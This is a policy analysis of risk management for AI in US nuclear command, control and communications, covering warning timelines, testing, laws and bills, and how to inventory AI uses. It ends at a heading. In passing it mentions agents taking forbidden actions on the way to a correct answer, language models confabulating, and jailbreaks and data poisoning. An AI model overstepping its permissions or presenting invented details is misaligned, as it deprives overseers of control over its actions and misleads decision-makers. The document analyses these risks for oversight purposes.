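# Risk management frameworks for using AI in nuclear command, control and communications

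## Nuclear command, control and communications, and where AI enters it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, command posts, procedures and people that carries warning of an attack to a state's leaders and carries their orders to its nuclear forces. The United States built most of its NC3 during the Cold War and is now modernising it while the old system keeps running. Digital equipment is replacing analogue, which makes it possible to use artificial intelligence (AI) in parts of the system that could not run it before. In this setting, a risk management framework is a standing procedure for finding the risks of each use of AI, measuring them, deciding whether to accept them and monitoring them afterwards, with named people responsible for each step.

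US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the President's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, from NC3, the equipment and organisation that make this possible. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. The distinction helps in judging AI because a program that ranks strike options for the President affects the exercise of authority, while one that reroutes messages around a jammed satellite changes only the means, even if both run on the same servers.

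The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists five functions of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and world events. Planning produces and revises plans for nuclear use. Decision-making covers review and consultation before any use, and force direction means carrying out the decision, including a decision to stop. Force management is the everyday work of training, maintaining and supplying the forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that about 200 or more separate systems serve these functions, and most of them also carry conventional military traffic.

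Russia's nuclear command system is as large and old as the American one. Saltini and her co-authors describe China's as simpler, with no Cold War hardware to retrofit, so China can add new technology faster. India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to their political centres and have fewer facilities, which raises the danger from a single failure.

### From a heat signature to an order

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) works through a hypothetical Russian first strike. Infrared satellites would probably give the first sign by detecting the heat of the rising missiles. The Department of Defense divides the work that follows into four steps. In surveillance, satellites and radars detect the event and report it. In correlation, analysts and software combine those reports with each other and with intelligence. In the warning step, staff speak to the sensor sites to check the automated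 displays. Assessment is a judgement of how likely it is that an attack is in progress. For North America, it depends partly on the personal judgement of the commander of North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD).

The President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then receive the assessment in an emergency conference. In Hays's account, early conferences weigh the warning data, later ones confirm the launch and go through the responses, and the last oversee the sending of orders. A President who decides to strike proves their identity with codes from a card and picks from a set of options. The Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates the nuclear forces, turn that choice into a short encrypted message and send it over several kinds of radio and satellite link at once. Crews check the codes before they act, and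 nobody can disable a land-based missile after launch.

All of these steps must fit within the missiles' flight time if the President is to have the choice of responding before impact. Hays puts the warning at as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only minutes for missiles launched from submarines or from nearby. He does not divide that time among the steps. In a hypothetical 25-minute flight, if detection and assessment take eight minutes, the conference three and sending the order four, the President has ten minutes to decide. Time spent on the other steps reduces the time for that decision, which is why a faster or surer assessment looks so attractive.

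Whether AI would give leaders more time is disputed. Hays thinks that, with good design, it could make warning data clearer, leaving time for longer conferences with more people. Participants in a February 2025 workshop, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), worried that quick analysis may instead encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict. They also noted that a state can gain decision time without AI, for instance by changing its doctrine. The United States does not publicly commit itself to launching at any particular point, whether on warning, after the first detonations or after riding out the attack. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks in other kinds of crisis. Staff could check a summary line by line over a week, but in a ten-minute emergency it might go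 to the President unchecked, so a framework has to specify how much decision time a tool's approval assumes.

Accounts also differ on how strict the check between sensors is. The Department of Defense says the most credible assessment comes from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as a radar and an infrared satellite. Saltini and colleagues go further and write that the US system triggers an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays thinks satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the President. AI could weaken the check however strict it is. If one algorithm processes both streams of data, a single flaw in it can corrupt both (a common-cause failure), and their agreement then proves very little.

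### Always and never

Under what Hays calls the always/never rule, nuclear weapons must work exactly as the President orders every time (positive control), and it must be impossible for anyone to use them without that order (negative control).

These demands conflict. Two people must act together to carry out an order, no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone, and electronic locks (permissive action links) keep most weapons from arming without the right code. These measures all protect the "never" requirement, but each also adds delay or another possible point of failure when an order is genuine. According to Hays, the designers of the locks added the delay deliberately, which is at odds with tuning software for speed.

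Warning software has the same problem on a smaller scale. An operator who sets it to raise an alarm on weaker evidence will miss fewer attacks but get more false alarms, of which early-warning systems have already produced several. A stricter setting has the opposite effect. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use to the official who has to approve the software. The official needs to know both error rates, and needs someone to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed attack.

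### What is in use, in development and proposed

Nuclear command, control and communications has long used automation. In the 1950s the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data, and by the 1970s US warning satellites could automatically distinguish missile plumes from background clutter. Saltini and colleagues report that software now combines and assesses sensor data, tracks the readiness of forces, lays out options for commanders and, once a human has made the launch decision, composes the authenticated order.

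Newer projects use software that learns from data. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes two in early warning. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. More recently the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans to fuse satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. In force management, the Air Force wants a single AI interface for Minuteman III maintenance data, which is now spread across 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report progress on AI for NC3 cybersecurity, but they judge that nuclear operations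 are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. In missile defence, which is adjacent to NC3, senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of the planned US Golden Dome, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

The proposals go much further. Hays discusses tools that would simulate an adversary's reactions during a crisis, reroute communications around jamming without waiting for an operator, and estimate which US forces had survived a first strike. Saltini and her co-authors expect planning software to continuously generate and re-rank strike options as new intelligence arrives.

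STRATCOM's commanders have supported AI while promising to keep people in charge. General Anthony Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that a human would take part in every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use (quoted in Hays). Admiral Richard Correll succeeded him that December (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In a speech in Tampa in August 2026, Correll said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* adds that he named decision-support tools and wargaming systems among the strategic uses, and said AI would not replace humans for key decisions. He also warned that states are experimenting with deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns aimed at government decision-making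 (Breaking Defense, *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, STRATCOM chief says*, 2026). At STRATCOM's symposium, he spoke of integrating AI and autonomous systems while the Pentagon modernises NC3, according to Salem's trade-press report *STRATCOM*.

The two commanders' assurances differ in scope. Cotton's covers actions that *inform* a presidential decision, so it should also cover warning and analysis. Correll's speech, as reported, refers to "key decisions", which could mean the launch decision and little else.

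The Pentagon classifies the directives under which it certifies NC3 systems, so outsiders cannot check what they require of AI. Saltini and her co-authors acknowledge that they had to infer many uses from open documents, and some of these inferences have little support. They treat OpenAI's partnership with three nuclear weapons laboratories, and a classified project between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), as signs that advanced AI is very probably already on its way into NC3. But the NNSA maintains warheads and does not run the command system, so research at its laboratories is weak evidence about what systems run in a warning centre.

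Sources disagree about whether AI is already used in NC3. The workshop participants said it is, mainly in early warning and signal processing. A few months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes. Most of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of "AI", since the workshop participants counted programs that follow fixed rules and Shanahan seems to have had newer systems in mind.

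### Four kinds of software, four kinds of test

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that programmers wrote, such as "raise an alert if the heat reading passes this level and the track is ballistic". Engineers can read the rules, compare them with the specification and test inputs on either side of each threshold. The Federation of American Scientists says the US currently fuses early-warning data this way, and thinks the military is probably exploring machine learning as well.

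A trained classifier learns its rule from examples, such as recordings of missile launches and harmless heat sources. Because nobody can find that rule by reading the code, testers have to measure how often the classifier errs on examples that were not used in training. The result holds only for conditions that resemble those test examples. No recordings of a large nuclear attack exist, so simulations have to be used instead.

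Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, produce text in response to text. There is usually no single right answer to score a reply against, a small change in the question's wording can change the reply, and the model may present false content with confidence (confabulation). Subject experts have to grade what the replies include and leave out. The workshop could not establish whether the United States was considering generative AI for NC3. Shanahan worries more about indirect use, in which an analyst elsewhere uses a language model to write a summary, the summary feeds a wider assessment, and the assessment reaches nuclear planners with no label showing that AI was used. He wants mandatory disclosure of any such use. Many people could now introduce AI output this way, since GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for access to AI models, has nearly 2 million users, according to GovCIO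 Media.

An agent is a model with tools and permission to take a series of actions, such as searching a database and then sending a message. Testers need to examine each action and the permissions that allowed it, because an agent may do something forbidden on the way to a correct final answer. Shanahan expects that enforcing prohibitions on agents will be far harder than directing them to a task.

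### TEVV and the steps of risk management

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) are four separate jobs, as an early-warning example shows. Agahi discusses the idea of a classifier that compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

Testing means running the classifier on past launches, simulated attacks and harmless events such as solar reflections, and recording its output. Evaluation means judging those results. Even an error rate of one in a thousand harmless events would produce ten false alarms a year if the sensors registered 10,000 such events annually (an invented figure). Verification checks whether the classifier meets its written specification, such as a requirement to answer within five seconds with one satellite out of action. Validation checks whether the specification suits the real job. If the engineers who wrote it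 listed only the missile types already in the signature library, the classifier could pass verification and then fail to recognise a new missile the first time an adversary fired one. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

The Department of Defense reports that it has turned its broad requirements for NC3, such as reliability and resilience, into specific, measurable criteria, which it checks through exercises, testing and analysis. Such criteria are suited to verification. Validation looks harder for software that learns because, as Shanahan points out, no current model or simulation captures the whole enterprise in a real crisis.

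Risk management is the procedure for acting on the evidence from TEVV. Someone identifies what could go wrong with a particular use, then estimates how likely that is and how bad it would be. An authorised official accepts the risk, orders changes to reduce it, or refuses the use. After deployment, someone keeps checking the estimates and reopens the decision if they no longer hold. The worst outcome of using AI in NC3 is a nuclear war, but estimates of likelihood have to rest largely on tests, simulations and expert judgement, whereas an airline regulator can draw on decades of accident records.

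Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no US guidance or metrics for assessing proposals to put AI into NC3, or for comparing them with alternatives that do not use AI. A procedure that considers only whether an AI tool is safe enough will miss any simpler technical upgrade or change in doctrine that would have gained the same minutes at less risk.

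## The rules that already apply, and what they leave out

The United States has general rules on military AI, cybersecurity and the safety of nuclear weapons, and each applies to some part of NC3. None of the public rules sets out how an official should decide whether an AI tool is safe enough to use there. The Pentagon's classified certification directives may fill some of these gaps. The public rules are easier to compare using a hypothetical example in which 40 analysts in a warning centre use a trained classifier to tell missile launches from harmless sources of heat.

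### A policy statement on AI and nuclear weapons

Congress sets defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Section 1638 of the act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, directly addresses AI in nuclear forces. Congress saw opportunities to use AI in protecting strategic communications and early-warning networks, in planning, and in modelling how warheads work. It also called for "particular care" that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. It declared a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it listed are the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and positive human action in executing the President's decisions, meaning a deliberate act by a person that every nuclear order needs before it takes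 effect.

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the section as a requirement, but Congress wrote "should" and included nothing to make the policy enforceable. The section provides no test for whether a tool compromises a safeguard, assigns no office to find out, and sets no deadline.

Section 1638's wording on human action is also narrower than General Cotton's assurance to the Senate. It covers only the execution of a presidential decision, whereas his assurance extended to actions that inform one. If the classifier mistook a solar reflection for a launch and the President ordered a strike in response, the crews who checked the codes and launched the missiles would satisfy the section's requirement for human action.

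In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader rule in its framework for AI in national security systems. It forbade agencies to remove the human from actions critical to informing and executing a President's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. It is doubtful whether the framework still applies. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned it, and on 5 June 2026 he issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), with new instructions on AI for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe several of those instructions in *The NDAA* but do not say whether the 2024 framework survives. Anyone who wants its prohibition in an NC3 framework would do better to state it there than to cite the 2024 document.

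### Autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, applies to weapons that can select and engage targets. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues write that three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before deployment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an urgent military need.

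Section 1061 of the FY2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of Congress of such waivers within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and state the reason for the waiver, the weapon and how long the waiver should last. Basumallik and colleagues argue that this leaves a loophole, because a waiver could run past its expected end without further notice.

The classifier falls outside all of this because it selects no target and fires nothing. Extending the directive to cover it would not help much either. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, takes it to mean human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and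 why to use a weapon, not manual control. The difficulty in a warning centre is instead how much of the classifier's output an analyst can properly check in the few minutes available.

The directive's text may also have changed. NSPM-11 ordered the Secretary of Defense to update it within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. Whether the Pentagon has issued the new version is unconfirmed, so the 2023 wording is safe to cite only as the baseline for that update.

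### Assessing the models that the Pentagon uses

Section 1533 of the FY2026 act comes closest to ordering a risk management framework. A team under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) must write a standard method for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. It must also set levels of assessment according to the risk of the final use and a process for approving uses. Basumallik and colleagues list three deadlines: the Pentagon had to set up the team by 1 June 2026, the method is due on 1 June 2027, and the department must finish assessing its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028.

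A "major" system is one with at least 500 users in the department each year, excluding systems that serve only research or testing and have not gone into operational use. GenAI.mil far exceeds that threshold, but the warning classifier has only 40 users. The Pentagon would therefore have a legal duty to assess GenAI.mil, a chatbot that drafts office memos, but not the classifier, which helps to decide whether a missile attack is under way.

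The section might still cover the classifier, because its wording leaves unclear how far the method applies to systems that are not "major", and because the team could use its power to set risk levels to bring NC3 tools in. The number of users could also pass 500 if it includes everyone who receives the classifier's output, rather than just the analysts at the console. Basumallik and colleagues think the exclusions may cover the department's highest-stakes systems, and they want Congress to ask how the department will assess them. A simpler fix would be to drop the user threshold for NC3 and require an assessment of every tool.

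Section 1535 creates a steering committee of senior officials to write policy on the evaluation, adoption and risks of advanced AI. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are its co-chairs. Congress set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for establishing the committee and wants a report by 31 January 2027. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months, so it may meet just three or four times before it reports. By the end of June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed, though the Pentagon has no duty to announce it. Its co-chairs are senior enough to settle a dispute over NC3, but Congress did not give them that task.

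Warning centres also use intelligence from agencies that have their own rules. Section 6603 of the FY2026 act requires these agencies to draw up testing standards for common uses of AI, with criteria that include safety, performance and trustworthiness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The same warning officer could therefore receive an intelligence summary and the classifier's output after each had met a different standard, and neither standard would cover using the two together.

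### General frameworks for AI risk and cybersecurity

The best-known general guide is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means writing policies and making people responsible for them. "Map" means describing the setting in which AI is used, the people who rely on it and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them and doing it.

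The NIST framework works reasonably well for the classifier. Mapping would show that the classifier's output can reach the commander of NORAD within minutes, and measuring would give rates for both missed launches and false alarms. Managing would mean accepting the risk, reducing it or rejecting the use. But the framework is voluntary, and NIST lets whoever applies it decide how much risk is acceptable. Two offices could follow every step and still disagree about whether ten false alarms a year is too many.

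The Pentagon's cybersecurity framework, by contrast, is mandatory for the department's information systems. Staff categorise a system by the harm that would follow if someone read or altered its data or made it unavailable. They choose security controls to match, put them in place and assess them. An authorising official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and let the system operate, after which monitoring continues. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, with more automation and continuous monitoring.

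Congress has been extending these rules to AI. Section 1512 of the FY2026 act requires a security policy for all AI in the department, covering threats such as data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from) and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Section 1513 does something similar for contractors who develop or host the department's AI, and a progress report on it was due on 16 June 2026. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon must weigh how much the contractor rules would improve security against how much they would slow AI down. The Congressional Research Service also lists section 1521, which sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud-hosted systems.

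Security rules matter for NC3, where an intruder could try to fake an attack or hide one. But they do not cover unintentional errors, such as those caused by distribution shift. An authorising official who looked only at security would find nothing wrong with a classifier that fails on a new type of missile.

### Nuclear surety

Nuclear surety is the body of rules meant to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. It binds the military units that handle the weapons and, for the warheads, the NNSA. The Pentagon's standards call for positive measures to prevent accidental nuclear explosions, deliberate unauthorised or inadvertent arming or launch, and the theft or loss of a weapon. They also set numerical limits for accidental detonation.

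AI inside a weapon, its locks or its launch equipment would have to meet these standards. The warning classifier is much further from the weapon, and surety standards do not cover whether the information given to the President is accurate. They treat a launch on a valid presidential order as authorised, even if the order was a response to a false alarm. In that case, the weapons would have worked as intended and the crews would have obeyed the rules, so the launch would not have breached any surety standard. Surety engineers have decades of experience with very rare and very serious failures, so their methods are still worth borrowing.

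### The FY2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the FY2027 act, finished on 10 June 2026, was more specific than any of this. It would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the proposal to a dispute over contract terms that broke out in February between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Most of the draft's AI text follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June.

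How much the ban covers depends on how one reads the word "for". The Coons-Reed bill would forbid the Secretary of Defense to use AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon". A broad reading could rule out a program that ranks strike options for the President, while a narrow one rules out only a machine that makes the decision. The Arms Control Association seems to take the narrow view, since it notes that the committee's text, unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, does not ban AI in nuclear targeting. The classifier would fall outside the ban on the narrow reading, and perhaps on the broad one too, because its output feeds an assessment that comes before any decision. The Coons-Reed version also binds only the Secretary, although the decision belongs to the President, and it lets other statutes make exceptions.

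The same bill has detailed rules for testing. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering would review a system before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding. The second review would include confirming that someone is monitoring for changes in the system's environment, input data and use, which is the right check for distribution shift. Each approval would lapse after three years. A "substantially similar variant" of an approved system would count as approved, so whether a retrained model needs new approval would depend on whether it is such a variant.

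The bill gives the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) the job of ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Testers would have to look for unanticipated behaviour, repeat cyber tests, and check after each change that critical safety features still work. Trained operators would need a clear way to switch functions on and off. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's text gives DOT&E the same role, in a year when the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

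This testing may not apply to the classifier. The Coons-Reed bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from its policy and its reviews, and the testing rules cover only systems under that policy. The exemption does not lift the launch ban. But the bill also regulates "artificial intelligence capabilities" as a category separate from weapons, so a lawyer could argue either way. Even if the tests applied, some of the checks, such as whether the system completes engagements within the intended time and area, would make no sense for warning software. The bill's two risk levels are also very coarse. An AI capability is placed on the higher level if its failure would severely affect its mission or if it uses data that the Privacy Act protects, so the classifier could share a level with a personnel database. If the committee kept these features, its draft has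 the same problems.

Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, classes as "high-consequence" any use relating to NC3, along with military decision support in time-sensitive operations (U.S. Senate, 2026). That wording would cover the classifier however many users it has, and whether or not it counts as a weapon.

The committee's draft would also create a repository of incidents, including near misses. This would be valuable for NC3, where false alarms are among the few sources of real evidence.

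On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the act. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers published versions that day and that differences remained. It is unconfirmed whether the launch ban, the test criteria and the incident repository survived the negotiations. The research and testing title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains a "test and evaluation repository", but it belongs to the Pentagon's centre for test resources and appears to be different from the Senate's record of incidents. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, a one-page summary, promises faster development of autonomous systems and mentions no limits on AI. This is only weak evidence that negotiators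 dropped the provisions, because a summary that short could easily omit them. Until someone finds the provisions in the final act, a framework should treat them as proposals.

### Speed and guardrails

While Congress was drafting these limits, the administration was pressing for faster adoption. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 includes the phrase "speed wins" and the claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", both quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. According to Lawfare, he also said that the world's leading AI models would very soon be on every network in the department, including classified ones. Analysts whose summaries feed nuclear planning could use a language model on a classified network.

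NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement so that they can bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. The deadline was 3 October 2026, about eight months before the assessment method under section 1533 is due, so new models may well be in use before the standard for judging them exists. The memorandum also addresses control, as one stated purpose of revising Directive 3000.09 every year is to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command.

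Some supporters of guardrails accept the case for speed. Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, agree that China and Russia are adding AI to their forces at an accelerating pace and that falling behind could cost the United States a decisive advantage. They argue that "speed must be matched with care" because lethal autonomous systems in particular are new. In October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), urged Congress to write protections for safety, ethics and legal obligations into the FY2027 act.

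For NC3, the argument for speed depends on how much harm a delay would do. An army that gets better drones a year late may lose battles in the meantime, but a warning centre that gets its classifier a year late still has the existing system, and it is hard to see why the delay would make an adversary more tempted to attack. A faulty classifier could contribute to a decision that nobody can reverse. Waiting carries its own nuclear risk, however, if old equipment is failing or if AI is the best way to keep intruders out of NC3 networks. The quoted passages of the January strategy don't distinguish between these uses. An NC3 framework has to, and for most warning and decision-support tools the general case for speed looks weak.

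### What other nuclear states have promised

The broadest international pledge dates from 2022, when the United States, Britain and France said at a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. In February 2023 the United States included the same commitment in a draft political declaration on military AI, then left it out of the version that other states joined that November. The commitment appeared again in the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit in Seoul, which about 60 states endorsed but China did not.

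China did accept a narrower formula in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The difference between this formula and the broader one, like that between Cotton's assurance and section 1638, is in what leads up to the decision. A state could let AI assess the warning, rank the responses and recommend one, and still say truthfully that a human had decided. Neither leader defined "control", and the statement has no means of verification. It is still the only such joint statement by the United States and China.

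Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea did not join either the three-power pledge or the Lima statement. Russia also keeps Perimeter, a Soviet-built system for passing on launch orders if an attack destroys the leadership, and outsiders disagree about how much of it is automatic. Both texts are political pledges, so they give anyone building a US framework little to test against. The three-power wording is still a useful minimum because it covers tools that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out.

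The table sets out where each instrument stops.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it provides | What it leaves out for NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638, FY2025 act | The US government, as a statement of policy | A list of nuclear safeguards that AI should not compromise | A test, an owner and a deadline; human action in informing decisions |
| 2024 national security AI framework | Federal agencies, if still in force | A human role in informing and executing nuclear decisions | Certainty about its legal standing |
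| Directive 3000.09 and section 1061, FY2026 act | Department of Defense | Senior review of autonomous weapons; notice to Congress of waivers | Warning and decision-support software |
| Section 1533, FY2026 act | Department of Defense | A standard assessment method by June 2027 | A clear duty to assess tools with fewer than 500 users |
| Section 1535, FY2026 act | Senior Pentagon officials | A report on advanced AI by January 2027 | Any specific task on NC3 |
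| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody; it is voluntary | Four functions: govern, map, measure, manage | An acceptable level of risk |
| Cybersecurity framework and sections 1512 and 1513, FY2026 act | Department of Defense and its AI contractors | Security controls and a decision on whether a system may operate | Errors that involve no attacker |
| Nuclear surety rules | Units that handle nuclear weapons; NNSA for warheads | Protection against accidents and unauthorised use | A valid order that responds to a false warning |
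| Senate committee's FY2027 draft | Department of Defense, if enacted | A launch ban, test criteria and an incident repository | AI in nuclear targeting; possibly all software that is not a weapon |
| Three-power pledge (2022) and Lima statement (2024) | The states that made them, politically | Human control over nuclear use | Definitions and verification; Russia and four other nuclear states |

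## Listing the uses of AI and sorting them by risk

The first step is to make an inventory of every use of AI that could affect NC3, because nobody can accept or refuse the risk of a tool they don't know about. Each entry should describe a use rather than a product. A language model that drafts office memos and also summarises warning data needs two entries, because those uses carry very different risks.

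The Pentagon could build on its internal inventory of AI uses, which CDAO (2024) reported that it maintains in line with the requirements for other federal agencies. Outsiders cannot see what the inventory contains, and the civilian rules would be a poor model for NC3. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2025) lets agencies certify that they use certain commercial off-the-shelf AI instead of reporting each instance, unless the use is high-impact. It exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies even from that certification. An NC3 inventory that also omitted such software would miss the ordinary language models through which, Shanahan warns, unlabelled AI text could reach nuclear planners.

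### What an entry records

Two hypothetical systems illustrate what an entry in the list must contain. The launch classifier is a trained model that the 40 warning-centre analysts use. The summary model is a large language model that drafts a one-page summary of sensor and intelligence reports for people joining a warning conference.

| Field | Launch classifier | Summary model |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Labels each infrared event "launch" or "harmless", with a confidence score | Drafts the summary; does not recommend a response |
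| Kind of model | Neural network trained for this one task | General-purpose large language model |
| Supplier | Defence contractor | Commercial AI company; a contractor runs the model on a classified network |
| Data | Recorded launches, harmless events and simulated attacks | Mostly public text in training; about 20 classified reports at each use |
| Who acts on the output | The analysts, then the commander of NORAD | A duty officer, then everyone in the conference |
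| Time to check it | Two minutes | One minute |
| If it stops | The older fixed-rule software is still running | The officer briefs from the original reports |
| If it is wrong | Analysts may dismiss a real attack or report a false one | Leaders may act on an invented or missing detail |

The last two rows are separate because a backup helps mainly with the first kind of failure. If the summary model crashes, the duty officer notices at once and reads the original reports. If it leaves out the one radar that detected nothing, the page still looks complete and the officer has no reason to check the reports.

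An entry that says only "a human reviews the output" would hide how little time the officer has to check it. If the officer needs 15 seconds to skim each of the 20 reports, checking the summary against all of them would take five minutes. The officer has one minute, so 16 reports go unread. Recording each tool's supplier and training data could help someone spot a common cause of failure before two tools fail together. For example, one contractor may have supplied both the classifier and a supposedly independent radar program, and trained them on the same simulated attacks.

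*A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, a checklist from the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, includes questions that would make good extra fields. They cover whether a state has identified which functions need a backup, whether there are measurable signs that operators rely on a tool too much, and what keeps a tool within its defined uses throughout its life. The last question is the most pressing for the summary model, because an officer who likes the summaries will sooner or later ask the model what to do about them.

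### Tools outside NC3

Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Even a complete list of those would miss much of what nuclear decision-makers rely on, because surveillance, conventional command and cyber defence also use AI, and its output can reach them. For example, an image-recognition program that an intelligence agency runs for ordinary purposes could miscount the mobile missile launchers leaving their bases, leading an analyst to report that the adversary is dispersing its forces. If the launch classifier gave an ambiguous result two days later, everyone in the warning centre would already be inclined to read it as a real launch. Shanahan worries that the people deciding may not know that AI was involved.

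*Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) also argues that malfunctions and manipulated data in intelligence platforms and conventional forces can affect nuclear decisions. The boundary of NC3 also differs between countries. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the US definition includes the infrastructure for all five functions. Two governments could therefore mean very different things when they each declare that they have listed all AI in their NC3.

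A workable rule is to trace information backwards from the warning assessment, the list of options and the order itself. A tool is included, whoever owns it, if an error in the information it supplies could change what the commander or the President believes. Applied strictly, this rule would bring in a large part of the intelligence community, so the more distant tools might need only a short entry giving the owner, the output and a label that stays attached to the output. Shanahan wants the influences mapped from the most likely to the most dangerous, which is a sensible order for working through them.

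But tracing backwards from American decision-makers misses the tools that affect another country's decision-makers. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, imagines an AI with authority to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the other side's nuclear forces, that side may think a much worse attack has begun, so the AI adds to nuclear risk even though it is well outside nuclear command.

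According to Su and colleagues, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan in May 2025, and one hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The missile's speed and target probably mattered more than its guidance software, so this is weak evidence about AI in particular. But it does show why an inventory needs a second list covering conventional and cyber tools that could hit, blind or break into another state's nuclear command.

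### Published ways of sorting

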